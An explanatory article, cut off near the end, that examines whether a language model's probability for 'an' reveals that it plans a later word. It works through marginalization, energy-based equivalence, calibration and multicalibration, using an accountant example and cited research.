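# Does the probability of "an" show that a language model looks ahead? Calibration, marginalization and commitment to a later word

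## How a language model gives "an" a probability

A language model is a computer program that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. Chatbots and writing assistants use such models to produce text by predicting one small piece, adding a piece to the text, and predicting again. The English indefinite article has two forms, "a" and "an", and the correct form depends on how the following word sounds. The model therefore has to produce the article before the word that determines which form is correct. Researchers are interested in this because it seems to offer an easy test of whether a model works out what it will write in advance.

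### Tokens, context and the forward pass

The small pieces are tokens, which *Words, Morphemes, and Characters* (Mueller, 2026) defines as the units of a model's input, usually but not always smaller than words. A short, frequent word such as "an" is normally a single token, and a longer or rarer word may take two or three. The token for "an" can also begin some rarer words, so its probability is very slightly higher than the article's, but the difference is negligible where an article is likely. The tokens so far make up the context, and the computation is the same whether a person typed them or the model produced them.

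A forward pass is one complete run of the network's computation. It takes the context as input and outputs a score, called a logit, for every token in the model's vocabulary. Logits can be positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results, so that all the values are positive and add up to 1. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with the context "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four tokens. Scores of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. A real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, including "an". The model computes a next-token probability for "an" in every context, even those where an article would be absurd.

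The network's only input is the context. In the kind of model discussed here, which Jurafsky and Martin call a decoder, information flows only from left to right, so the model cannot use a word it has not yet written. If the probability of "an" reflects the word after it, it can do so only through the earlier words.

Training makes this possible. The training program runs the model over large amounts of existing text and compares its probabilities at each position with the token that actually came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. If the text has "an" and the model gave it 0.6, the penalty is about 0.5; if the model gave it 0.1, the penalty is about 2.3. The program then adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower the average penalty. At the position of the article, the penalty depends only on the probability given to the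 article, and a correct guess at the noun doesn't reduce it directly. But a network that can narrow down the noun from the context will also predict the article better, so training still favors that ability to some extent.

Once training has fixed the weights, the forward pass is deterministic. The network computes the same list of probabilities whenever it is given the same context, and it uses no random sampling to arrive at a figure such as 0.6 for "an".

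### Drawing a token

A separate step picks one token from the list of probabilities. In sampling, the program picks at random, weighted by probability, so a token with probability 0.44 comes up in 44% of draws. In greedy choice, it always picks the most probable token. Either way, the program adds the new token to the context and starts another forward pass. After "So long and thanks for", it might pick "all", and the next pass then runs on "So long and thanks for all". According to Jurafsky and Martin, greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive, and plain sampling produces weird sentences because the many improbable tokens have enough combined probability that one is picked fairly often.

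The usual remedy is to divide every score by a number, the temperature, before applying softmax. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between the scores, and one above 1 narrows them. The effect in the textbook's four-token example is as follows.

| Token | Score | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
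| the | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

As the temperature approaches 0, sampling approaches the greedy choice. A temperature of τ raises the ratio of any two tokens' probabilities to the power 1/τ. Suppose a forward pass gives "an" 0.6 and "a" 0.4. The odds in favour of "an" are 3 to 2 at temperature 1, 9 to 4 at 0.5, and about 58 to 1 at 0.1, although the network does the same computation in all three cases. The greedy choice is always "an". Someone who sees only the printed texts, and finds "an" in all hundred of them, therefore cannot tell whether the model gave it 0.6 or 0.99. The probability at temperature 1 shows this difference, so it is the one that matters here.

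Commercial models' answers vary from one attempt to the next even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, traces this variation to rounding. Given exactly the same set of requests, the forward pass is "run-to-run deterministic". But a server processes many people's requests in one batch, and the size of the batch changes with demand. This changes the order in which the hardware adds up numbers, which changes the last digits of the sums. The company gave a large Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company switched to arithmetic that does not depend on batch size, all 1,000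 texts were identical.

The variation in that test therefore came from the load on the server, not from randomness inside the model. Rounding errors this small can change a greedy choice only when the top tokens have almost equal probabilities. They make it harder to reproduce a text exactly, but they are no reason to treat the probability of "an" as random.

### The rule for "a" and "an"

English uses "a" before a consonant sound and "an" before a vowel sound, but spelling doesn't reliably show which sound a word begins with. "Hour" takes "an" because its h is silent, while "uniform" takes "a" because it begins with the same sound as "you". *Indefinite Articles*, a page of Purchase College's style guide, gives the example "an HTML document describing a HUD program", where the articles differ because people spell out "HTML" but pronounce "HUD" as a word. Pronunciation also varies between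 speakers, so Americans mostly say "an herb" and the British say "a herb". A model trained only on text has no access to sounds, so whatever it learns of the rule comes from which words followed each article in its training data.

The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word, which need not be the noun. Scribbr's *When to Use A vs. An*, a guide for students, contrasts "an apple" with "a delicious apple". Similarly, we write "a kite" but "an old kite", and "an accountant" but "a certified accountant".

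This makes the link between article and noun much weaker. A writer who is certain that the sentence will end in "accountant" can still correctly write "a" because "certified" comes first, and a writer who is certain of "bookkeeper" can write "an" because the phrase will be "an experienced bookkeeper". The article determines only whether the next word begins with a vowel sound, which leaves thousands of possible words.

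### "Someone who handles financial records is"

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used the unfinished sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" in experiments on the Qwen-3 family of language models. Most English speakers would probably continue with "an accountant". They could also write "a bookkeeper", "an auditor" or "a certified accountant", or skip the article and write "responsible for".

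In practice, the models tended to produce tokens other than an article when given the sentence alone, so Hanna and Ameisen put a finished sentence of the same pattern before it, such as "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist." With that example in the context, an article is the obvious next token, and the open question is whether it will be "a" or "an".

Suppose the model gives "an" the highest probability and the program prints it. No word in the context requires "an". "A" is more common in English, so a model that followed overall frequency would favour "a" here, as would one that copied the article from the sentence about the biologist. Something in the phrase "handles financial records" must have made "an" more probable, and the obvious candidate is the noun the phrase suggests, "accountant". If the phrase were "bakes bread", the expected noun would be "baker" and the expected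 article "a". It looks very much as if "accountant" were already present somewhere in the network, one step before it could appear in the text.

The finished text is weaker evidence of looking ahead than it seems. Once the program has printed "an", the next forward pass runs on "Someone who handles financial records is an", and any competent model will put nearly all its probability on words that begin with a vowel sound. Suppose the model had given "an" a probability of only 0.1 and the draw happened to select it. The sentence may well still end in "accountant", but in that case the noun was chosen to fit the article. A reader of the finished sentence cannot tell this case from one in which the expected noun determined the article. Any information about the later word is in the probability that "an" had before the draw.

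A high probability for "an" in this context is also simply good prediction, because people who complete the sentence often write "accountant" and therefore "an". One argument concludes that a good probability for "an" already amounts to looking ahead if the model is well calibrated. A model is well calibrated if, among all the cases to which it gives a probability p, the event happens in a fraction p of them. The argument relies on marginalization, which means obtaining the probability of an event by summing the probabilities of all the fuller outcomes that contain it. Here, those outcomes are all the continuations (sequences of tokens that could follow the text so far) that start with "an".

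If that argument is sound, it makes planning harder to detect in a model. Planning, in Hanna and Ameisen's definition, requires an internal representation of a later word that causes both the later production of that word and earlier wording that suits it. A model is committed to a later word when it has settled on that word and the alternatives no longer affect the output. A model could give "an" a high probability while "accountant" and "auditor" both remain possible, and so without any commitment. Perhaps it could even do so through a learned association between talk of financial records and the token "an", without representing any particular noun. If every good predictor gives "an" a high probability after "Someone who handles financial records is", regardless of how it works internally, it is far from clear that the choice of "an" can be evidence of a plan.

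## The argument that the probability of "an" sums over later words

Let c be the context "Someone who handles financial records is", and let w be the word directly after the article. P(an | c) is the probability that "an" comes next, and P(an, w | c) is the probability that the text continues with "an" and then w.

1. If the text continues with "an", exactly one word comes directly after it. "An accountant", "an auditor" and so on are therefore separate cases, and together they make up the whole of the case "an".
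2. So P(an | c) is the sum of P(an, w | c) over all words w.
3. Because "an" is correct only before a vowel sound, only words that begin with one add anything to the sum.
4. If a model's probability for "an" is right for the context c, it equals the true total of those cases.
5. So a right probability for "an" carries information about words that come later.

The LessWrong forum post *anticipation in llms*, about GPT-3 and GPT-4, observes that people usually have a rough idea of what they want to say before they type it. A program that estimates their next words very well might therefore seem to need to think ahead too, and this intuition is common. The numbered version of the argument is meant to show that such a program must think ahead.

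Premise 1 is true only if w is a whole word. "Account" is the beginning of "accountant", so a sum over strings of letters would count "an accountant" twice. To prevent this, w has to include the space or punctuation mark that ends the word. A text can also break off after "an", or a writer can put a comma there, but this happens too rarely to matter.

### A worked sum

Take the following invented figures for how people complete the sentence, leaving out the many rarer answers.

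| Continuation | Probability |
|---|---|
| an accountant | 0.50 |
| an auditor | 0.08 |
| an experienced bookkeeper | 0.02 |
| a bookkeeper | 0.22 |
| a certified accountant | 0.08 |
| no indefinite article | 0.10 |

The rows are mutually exclusive, and their probabilities add up to 1. Three of them start with "an", so P(an | c) is 0.50 + 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.60. In the same way, "a" has a probability of 0.30.

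Suppose the program draws "an". The rows without "an" drop out, and dividing the other three probabilities by their total, 0.60, makes them add up to 1. "Accountant" rises from 0.50 to about 0.83, "auditor" from 0.08 to 0.13, and "experienced" from 0.02 to 0.03. This is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of one event once another is known to have happened. All words that begin with a vowel sound fit "an" equally well, so the odds of "accountant" against "auditor" stay at 25 to 4. If the program had drawn "a" instead, "bookkeeper" would have risen to 0.73 and "certified" to 0.27.

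The noun "accountant" appears in two rows, once with each article, and its total probability is 0.58. A general formula in *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability of "an" if the noun is going to be "accountant". The probability of a next token, given a later event, is proportional to the token's ordinary probability times the probability of the event after that token. For "an" the product is 0.60 × 0.83 = 0.50, and for "a" it is 0.30 × 0.27 = 0.08. Dividing each by their total of 0.58 gives 0.86 for "an" and 0.14 for "a".

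The probability of "an" tracks the probability of a later noun only to the extent that the noun tends to come right after the article. If 0.40 of the probability moved from "an accountant" to "a certified accountant", the noun "accountant" would still have a probability of 0.58, but "an" would fall from 0.60 to 0.20. If "accountant" and "auditor" were instead swapped in the first two rows, "auditor" would become the most likely noun, but "an" would still have a probability of 0.60.

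### Every model satisfies the equation

The equation in premise 2 is a rule of probability, so it holds for any joint distribution, or assignment of probabilities to whole sequences. Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, call the total probability of all strings that begin in a certain way a prefix probability. They prove that dividing one prefix probability by another can turn any language model into one that works one symbol at a time. Someone with the probability of every possible text could calculate P(an | c) by adding up the probabilities of the texts that begin with c followed by "an", then dividing by the total probability of all texts that begin with c.

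Language models work in the opposite direction. As *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) explains, researchers define a modern language model through its next-token probabilities, and the probability of a whole string is the product of them. The model's probability for "an accountant" is therefore its probability for "an" times its probability for "accountant" after "an". Adding up over all words w gives

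P(an | c) × (the sum of P(w | c, an) over all w) = P(an | c) × 1.

The second factor is 1 because something has to come after "an". The sum therefore equals whatever probability the model gave to "an", even if that probability is absurd.

Vaishnavh Nagarajan's note *What does a language model model?* points out in a footnote that the network alone defines only a distribution over the next token. The joint distribution comes from the procedure that runs the network repeatedly, so a different procedure gives a different joint distribution. Sampling from the worked example at temperature 0.5 would raise the probability of "an" from 0.60 to about 0.8, and the probabilities of "an accountant", "an auditor" and the rest would then add up to about 0.8. The equation holds in both cases, although at most one of the two figures can be right.

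The sum holds even for a bigram model, one of the simplest language models, which predicts each word from only the word before it. Suppose that a large collection of text contains "is" a million times, and "an" comes next 12,000 times. The model gives "an" a probability of 0.012 after "is". If "accountant" follows one "an" in 2,000, the model gives "an accountant" a probability of 0.012 × 0.0005, or 0.000006. Adding the same product for every other word that follows "an" gives 0.012 again. Nearly all the words that follow "an" in the collection begin with a vowel sound, so the model's predictions also fit the rule in premise 3.

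But this model gives "an" a probability of 0.012 after "Someone who handles financial records is", "Someone who bakes bread is" and "The capital of France is". Nothing before the word "is" affects its output. It satisfies the first three premises without any foresight about the sentence, so the equation in premise 2 cannot show that a model looks ahead.

### What it takes to be right for a context

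The argument seems stronger than it is because P can mean two things. If P means the probabilities a model assigns, premises 1 to 3 amount to little more than the claim that those probabilities are consistent with each other. If it means the proportions in what people write, the same premises are facts about English and have no bearing on any model. The argument therefore depends on premise 4, which alone connects the two meanings by requiring the model's probability for "an" to match the total in human writing.

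*Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical description of how these systems work, calls the probability of a token, given the tokens before it in the body of existing text, the target next-token probability. The model has to match this number. For most contexts nobody can find it by counting, since a sentence of a dozen words may occur once or never in any collection. It is easier to think of it as the share of writers who would put "an" next if many of them independently reached this point.

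Suppose the target probability of "an" is 0.60 after the words about financial records and 0.02 after the words about baking bread. A model that is right in both contexts must give very different probabilities, because people go on to write different things in each. The bigram model's 0.012 is far too low for the first context, but it is right if the context is only the word "is", since "an" follows "is" 1.2% of the time in the collection. The argument therefore needs the model to be right for the full context. Whether real models are right in this sense, and whether good calibration would require it, are separate questions.

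If a model is right for the full context, the conclusion follows, but it is modest. When such a model gives "an" a probability of 0.60 here and 0.02 elsewhere, we can infer that a word with an initial vowel sound is much more likely here, but not which word. Someone could also arrive at 0.60 by counting which article a thousand writers used in this context, without reading the nouns, so it remains open whether a network that outputs 0.60 adds up the probabilities of later words.

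A model can sum over later words and still get the probabilities wrong. A hidden Markov model, an older and simpler type of sequence model, can add up the probabilities of all possible futures exactly and with little compute. Yidou-Weng and colleagues trained one to imitate the language model GPT2-large and tested it on the words "they fired the coach after just one". When they changed "coach" to "employee", its predictions for the next token hardly changed, although "season" and "game" fit a coach much better. The hidden Markov model gets the context wrong even though it sums over continuations, and the bigram model, which does no such sum, also gets it wrong.

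The LessWrong post objects to the intuition that good predictions need forethought, because a text can usually continue in so many ways that working out a handful of them won't improve a probability estimate much. This is a good objection for most sentences. After "The next thing she took out of the box was", perhaps no single noun has a probability above 0.01, so imagining five of them would barely help to predict the article. The objection is weaker for the accountant example. "An accountant" and "a bookkeeper" alone would put the share of "an" among the two articles at 0.50/0.72, or 0.69, which is close to the full table's 0.60/0.90, or 0.67. Researchers who use this kind of sentence have picked a case where a little forethought would help a lot.

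### From the next word to whole continuations

The sum can extend beyond one later word. P(an, accountant | c) is itself a sum over everything that could follow "accountant", and so on to the end of the text. The probability of "an" is therefore the sum of the probabilities, given c, of all complete texts that begin with c followed by "an".

In *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (December 2025, revised May 2026), Blondel, Sander and colleagues work out what this means for the scores inside a model. An autoregressive model, the kind described so far, scores one token at a time. An energy-based model gives each complete response a single score, then turns these scores into probabilities with a softmax over all possible responses instead of all possible tokens. Its probabilities therefore clearly take later words into account. Blondel and colleagues prove that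 any model of either type has an exact counterpart of the other type, with the same probability for every response.

The proof is easy to follow for a response with two steps. Let the first step y be the article, or its absence, and let the second step z be the rest of the phrase. The score of the whole phrase is the score of the first step, r(y), plus the score of the second, r(y, z). (This loses no generality, since one can always put the entire score on the last step.) With exp(x) for e to the power x, and Z for the sum over all phrases that softmax divides by, the energy-based model gives

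P(y, z) = exp(r(y) + r(y, z)) / Z.

To get the probability of y alone, add up over every z:

P(y) = exp(r(y)) × (the sum of exp(r(y, z)) over all z) / Z.

Now define V(y) as the natural logarithm of the sum in the brackets. The result becomes

P(y) = exp(r(y) + V(y)) / Z.

This is the softmax formula that a language model applies to its logits, with r(y) + V(y) as the logit. Here r(y) is the immediate score for the token y, and V(y) is the logarithm of a sum over everything that could come after it.

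The accountant example fits this pattern if the immediate score of every first step is 0 and the score of each second step is the logarithm of its percentage in the table of continuations.

| First step | Scores of what can follow | V | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| an | accountant 3.91, auditor 2.08, experienced bookkeeper 0.69 | 4.09 | 0.60 |
| a | bookkeeper 3.09, certified accountant 2.08 | 3.40 | 0.30 |
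| no article | everything else 2.30 | 2.30 | 0.10 |

V for "an" is the natural logarithm of 50 + 8 + 2, or 4.09. Softmax turns 4.09, 3.40 and 2.30 back into 60%, 30% and 10%.

For longer responses, the calculation starts at the last token and works backwards. Each token's score is its immediate score plus the V of the context it would create, where V is the log-sum of the scores of the tokens that could come next. Blondel and colleagues identify this as a case of the soft Bellman equation from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. In the ordinary Bellman equation, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the value of the best action that can follow. The soft version replaces that best value with a log-sum over all the actions that can follow, in which better actions count for more.

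This is premise 2 written in logarithms. Blondel and colleagues start from the chain rule of probability, by which the probability of a sequence is the product of its next-token probabilities. Their theorem therefore applies to bad models as well as good ones. Given the bigram model and a limit on response length, it yields an energy-based model that scores complete responses and gives each the same probability as the bigram model does. The equations now contain the log-sum over futures, but the sentence about financial records still has no effect on the article.

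### What a result in function space leaves open

Blondel and colleagues state their equivalence "in function space", which means the scores can be any function, as if a table had a separate entry for every combination of context and next token. Filling in that table from an energy-based model requires working backwards through every possible context, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 ten-token responses. A trained network, however, has a fixed number of weights and has to compute its score for "an" in one forward pass.

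The paper proves a bound on how far the two types of model can diverge if the network's scores are slightly off. For responses of up to T tokens, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, is at most 2T times the largest error in any score. This bound is loose for long responses, since at a thousand tokens it is two thousand times the largest error. Blondel and colleagues also show that some transformer, the type of network used in current language models, can make the error as small as one likes. Their proof requires the network's internal vectors to grow with the size of the vocabulary, and it doesn't show that training would find such a network.

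They then trained both types of model on synthetic languages with a small vocabulary and short responses, so that they could compute the sum over all responses exactly. The two types reached the same minimum loss, and their learning curves stayed very close. Converting the scores with the formula also made the trained autoregressive model's logits agree with those of the best energy-based model. This is good evidence that the mathematics describes what training does on very small problems, but much weaker evidence about English, where nobody can check the network's scores against the full sum.

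In some cases no practical network could give the right probability. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes documents that state a large number m and then its two prime factors. A program can write such a document quickly by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. A model that writes from left to right has to state m first. When it reaches "The prime factors of m are", the right next-token probabilities depend on the factors of m. If factoring large numbers is as hard as most mathematicians believe, no efficient model can compute those probabilities, although they exist and satisfy every equation in this argument. The same difficulty could arise with an article. If the document then gave the tenth digit of the smaller factor as "an eight" or "a seven", the model would presumably have to factor m to choose between "an" and "a".

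*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves a more general limit. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false, there are efficient autoregressive models and quick tests for which no efficient autoregressive model can produce exactly those of the original model's texts that pass the test. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction within a single model. Even when each next-token probability is quick to compute, finding the most probable complete sentence, or conditioning exactly on a property of the whole text, can be hard. The total for "an" is easy to get only because the model outputs it directly.

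A network could plausibly learn a good probability for "an" in the accountant sentence, where the likely continuations are few and familiar. But premise 4 is a claim about particular models and contexts, and the theorem cannot establish it for all of them at once.

Blondel and colleagues acknowledge this in their limitations section. They describe the next-token score as having a "dual task", because it has to model the immediate score and also implicitly compute the value of all possible futures, with an architecture that has access only to the past. Their main results ignore training and approximation errors. They use the theorem to dispute Bachmann and Nagarajan's 2024 argument that next-token training is short-sighted and leads to planning failures. They reply that the lowest possible loss already requires the right log-sum over futures, so such failures must come from the difficulty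 of reaching that minimum. This is a fair defence of the training objective, but it doesn't show how close any actual model has come to the minimum.

The paper's lay summary at the machine-learning conference ICML goes further and says that a model which learns to predict the next word perfectly is "acting as if it had planned out its entire response in advance". This claim is limited to perfect prediction, and "as if" makes it a claim about behavior. The theorem compares the probabilities that two models give to responses, so it doesn't distinguish between two networks with the same probabilities, even if only one represents "accountant" internally. Whether a network plans in Hanna and Ameisen's sense depends on that internal difference.

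### Probabilities do not fix the scores

A real model's logits alone don't reveal the log-sum over futures, V. In the equation, the logit for "an" is an immediate score plus V, but the same probabilities are compatible with many ways of dividing a score between present and future.

In the worked example, the immediate score of "an" was 0 and its future term was 4.09. We can move the 4.09 to the immediate score and subtract 4.09 from the score of everything that can follow "an". "Accountant" drops from 3.91 to −0.18, "auditor" from 2.08 to −2.01 and "experienced bookkeeper" from 0.69 to −3.40. Each phrase keeps the same total score, so no probability changes, but the log-sum of the new scores is 0. If we do the same for "a" and for the row with no article, every future term becomes 0, and "an" still has a probability of 0.60.

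*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) discusses this freedom in connection with training models on human preferences. It relies on a 1999 result by Ng and colleagues that the best policy doesn't change if one adds a quantity to the reward for entering a state and subtracts it again on leaving. The paper also shows that any language model's logits are the optimal scores for some reward function, though perhaps not a "smooth or well-behaved" one. A model's logits can therefore satisfy the soft Bellman equation however badly the model predicts English.

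Nagarajan's note reaches a similar conclusion from the training loss. The loss depends only on the probabilities, and adding the same constant to all the logits in a context doesn't change the probabilities that softmax produces. For example, logits of 4.09, 3.40 and 2.30 give "an", "a" and no article the same probabilities as logits of 0, −0.69 and −1.79. Training therefore determines what the next-token probabilities should be, but not the overall size of the logits.

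Nagarajan wrote the note in response to *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models* (2026), in which Minut, Dewidar and Masi propose a way to detect when a model is making things up. They take the logit of a token the model has just produced and subtract the log-sum of the logits at the next position. They treat a large difference as a sign that the token was a mistake. Blondel and colleagues use the same subtraction to recover the immediate score from an autoregressive model. Minut and colleagues expect the two quantities to match because they read the logits as tracking the probability of the whole sequence so far. Nagarajan had always read a logit as a measure of how likely a token is compared with its rivals in the same context, and on that reading the two quantities need not match.

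He isn't sure that his reading is complete, since the method does seem to work. He guesses that training by small adjustments tends to produce large, sharply separated logits in familiar contexts and flatter ones in bizarre contexts. The size of the logits would then carry some information about how plausible the text so far is, even though the loss doesn't require it. He leaves open whether this can be stated mathematically. For the choice between "a" and "an", only the difference between the logits has a definite meaning. If "an" is twice as likely as "a", its logit is 0.69 higher, regardless of how much of either logit one attributes to the future.

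## What calibration guarantees and what it does not

The fourth premise of the argument requires a model's probability for "an" to be right for the full context. Tests have often found language models to be well calibrated, but calibration is a much weaker property, so these results do not establish the premise.

In what follows, f(c) is the probability a model assigns to "an" in context c. The model is calibrated for "an" over a collection of contexts if, for every forecast p it makes, a fraction p of the contexts with f(c) = p continue with "an". A calibrated model can still be wrong about individual contexts, because calibration only requires f(c) to equal the true share P(an | c) on average over all the contexts with the same forecast, and those contexts may have nothing else in common.

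### Two calibrated forecasters

Suppose 20 of 100 contexts continue with "an". Forecaster A gives "an" a probability of 0.20 in every context, which matches the 20% that continue with "an", so A is calibrated. Forecaster B gives 0.90 in 20 of the contexts and 0.025 in the other 80. "An" follows in 18 of the 20 and 2 of the 80, so B is also calibrated.

A could have made these forecasts from the base rate alone (how often "an" occurs overall), but B must have used something in the contexts to tell the 20 from the 80.

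The bigram model from the previous section is in a similar position to A. Its probabilities are the frequencies in the text used to count its word pairs, so it is perfectly calibrated on that text even though it uses only the last word of the context. A well-calibrated next-token predictor therefore need not look ahead.

Log loss does distinguish the two forecasters. It is the average of the penalty used in training, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Here we score only whether the next word was "an". A's penalty is 1.61 when "an" follows and 0.22 when it doesn't, so its average is 0.20 × 1.61 + 0.80 × 0.22, or about 0.50 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). B's average is about 0.33 in the 20 contexts and 0.12 in the 80, or 0.16 overall.

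### Calibration and resolution

Log loss is a strictly proper score. This means that if an event happens with frequency q, a forecaster gets the lowest average penalty by giving exactly q, and any other number does worse. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) lists the Brier score as another example. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. The meteorologist Allan Murphy split the average Brier score into three terms in 1973, and Bröcker's *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extended the split to every strictly proper score:

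average score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the score of a forecaster who always gives the base rate, for example by predicting the same chance of rain every day of the year. *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) calls this the climatology forecast. Resolution measures how far the forecasts separate contexts where the event is likely from those where it is not. To calculate it, we group the contexts by forecast and compare the actual frequency in each group with the base rate. To calculate calibration error, we compare each group's forecast with its actual frequency. For log loss, both comparisons use the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

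A third forecaster, C, helps to distinguish the terms. C picks out the same 20 contexts as B but is too cautious, giving a probability of 0.60 in those contexts and 0.10 elsewhere.

| Forecaster | Probability of "an" | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 in all 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.90 in 20, 0.025 in 80 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
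| C | 0.60 in 20, 0.10 in 80 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

C is the only miscalibrated forecaster of the three, and still has less than half of A's loss.

Both properties lower log loss. In a group of contexts with forecast p and actual frequency q, the average penalty is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). This is lowest when p equals q, so any miscalibration raises the loss. The minimum is the entropy of q, which is greatest at q = 0.5 and falls towards 0 as q approaches 0 or 1. A forecaster who sorts the contexts into groups with more extreme frequencies therefore lowers the loss further, even if the forecasts were already calibrated.

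We could correct C's forecasts without reading any contexts, by changing every 0.60 to 0.90 and every 0.10 to 0.025. No such relabelling would improve A's forecasts, because A gives the same number everywhere. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) makes the same point about proper scores in general. Recalibrating a finished forecast can remove only the calibration error, and recovering information lost between the context and the number requires a different forecast. B may have lost some information too. If "an" follows in all of the first ten contexts where B gives 0.90 and in eight of the other ten, 0.90 is too low for the first ten and too high for the rest, but B is still calibrated because "an" follows in 18 of the 20.

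Measuring these terms for a real network takes some care because it rarely gives exactly the same probability twice. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out that when all the forecasts differ, resolution and uncertainty cancel out and the calibration error equals the whole score. Researchers therefore have to group similar probabilities, and the result depends somewhat on how they group them.

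### The repaired premise

The argument needs calibration within groups of contexts that differ in what is likely to come next. We can replace premise 4 with the following:

4. Take the contexts that share some feature which helps to predict the later word. Among those to which the model gives "an" the probability p, a fraction p continue with "an".

If this holds within a group, the model's average forecast there equals the frequency of "an". If "an" is common after talk of financial records and rare after talk of baking bread, the model's output must therefore vary with the feature. A and the bigram model fail this test in both groups.

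The formal version of this requirement is multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum introduced in 2018. They were concerned about predictors that are calibrated for a population but badly wrong for some groups within it. A predictor is multicalibrated for a collection of groups if it is calibrated within every one of them, up to a small tolerance α. For every group G and every forecast p, this means

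| P(an | c is in G and f(c) = p) − p | ≤ α.

The groups can overlap. If the only group is the set of all contexts, this is ordinary calibration. If each context is its own group, the model has to be right about every context, as the original premise 4 requires. The useful cases lie in between, and the 2018 paper concentrates on groups that a program of limited size can recognize, such as contexts that mention financial records. A model could satisfy the condition for that group by linking mentions of financial records to a higher rate of "an", so even the repaired premise doesn't require it to represent "accountant".

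Training gives some reason to expect multicalibration. A network that behaved like A could cut its loss by 0.34 nats per context if it learned to recognize B's 20 contexts. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, assume that a base model, which has had only the initial training on existing text, has almost no such easy improvements left. They cite a 2024 theorem by Błasiok and colleagues as partial support. Roughly, if a small network can compute a set of corrections, the network with the lowest loss in a somewhat larger class has almost nothing to gain from them. But training may not find that network.

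I would therefore expect a large base model to be roughly multicalibrated for features that are common and easy to recognize.

 

The evidence on the article itself is less encouraging. GPT-2 gives "an" too little probability, and small Qwen-3 models fail on sentences like the one about financial records.

### Calibration of whole answers

Most tests of next-token calibration use multiple-choice questions, where a single token is the whole answer. Nakkiran and colleagues tested whether base models are also calibrated about the meaning of longer answers. For each question, they put five worked examples in the context and drew 50 answers at temperature 1. They grouped answers with the same meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer, and took the largest group's share of the 50 answers as the model's confidence. A model is semantically calibrated if its confidence matches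 its accuracy, so that its most common answer is correct on 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%.

They ran more than 650 evaluations, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable weights of a network), on two sets of math problems and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Larger models were more accurate but no better calibrated, and models with under a billion parameters did about as well on calibration as the rest. As with A and B, a small model can know much less and still be calibrated, so a model can have good calibration scores and still fail to predict "an" before "accountant".

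Training on single tokens can produce calibration over meanings only if the model can correct its answers as it writes them. Suppose a model in the previous section's worked example is too confident in the noun "accountant", and halving the weight of every continuation with that noun would fix the error. After rescaling, "an" drops from 0.60 to 0.49 and "a" rises from 0.30 to 0.37. The model has to make this change at the article, before it reaches the noun. To get the size of the change right, its computation must reflect that 83% of the continuations with "an" lead to "accountant", compared with 27% of those with "a".

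Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can make corrections of this kind if it receives the original next-token probability and the model's own probability of ending up with its most likely answer, measured at the start and after each candidate token. They therefore predict that a base model will be semantically calibrated if it can easily learn to predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, even if it can't identify the correct answer.

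To test this, they trained small add-ons to the weights of five Qwen2.5 base models, using grade-school math problems. Each add-on had to immediately give the answer that the model would have reached in its usual style, including after step-by-step reasoning. Models tended to be better calibrated where the add-on more closely matched their real distribution of answers. Base models that reasoned step by step on math problems were poorly calibrated, which fits the prediction, because a model usually can't predict its answer before working through the problem. They were underconfident. The most common answer was nearly always right, but it made up too small a share of the 50 answers.

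This connects calibration with foresight more closely than the original argument does, but the evidence is limited. Nakkiran and colleagues fully prove that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no correction of this type would lower its loss. The step from there to what a network can easily learn is partly conjecture, and the test of it is a correlation on one dataset. Even if an add-on learns to predict the answer, the original network may not have been using such a prediction.

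### Calibration over long texts

A model can give good next-token probabilities on human text even if its own long texts drift away from human writing. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) measured this drift in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*. A model is entropy calibrated if its entropy, which is its average uncertainty while it generates text, equals its log loss on human text. The two would be equal if the model's distribution over texts matched the human one exactly.

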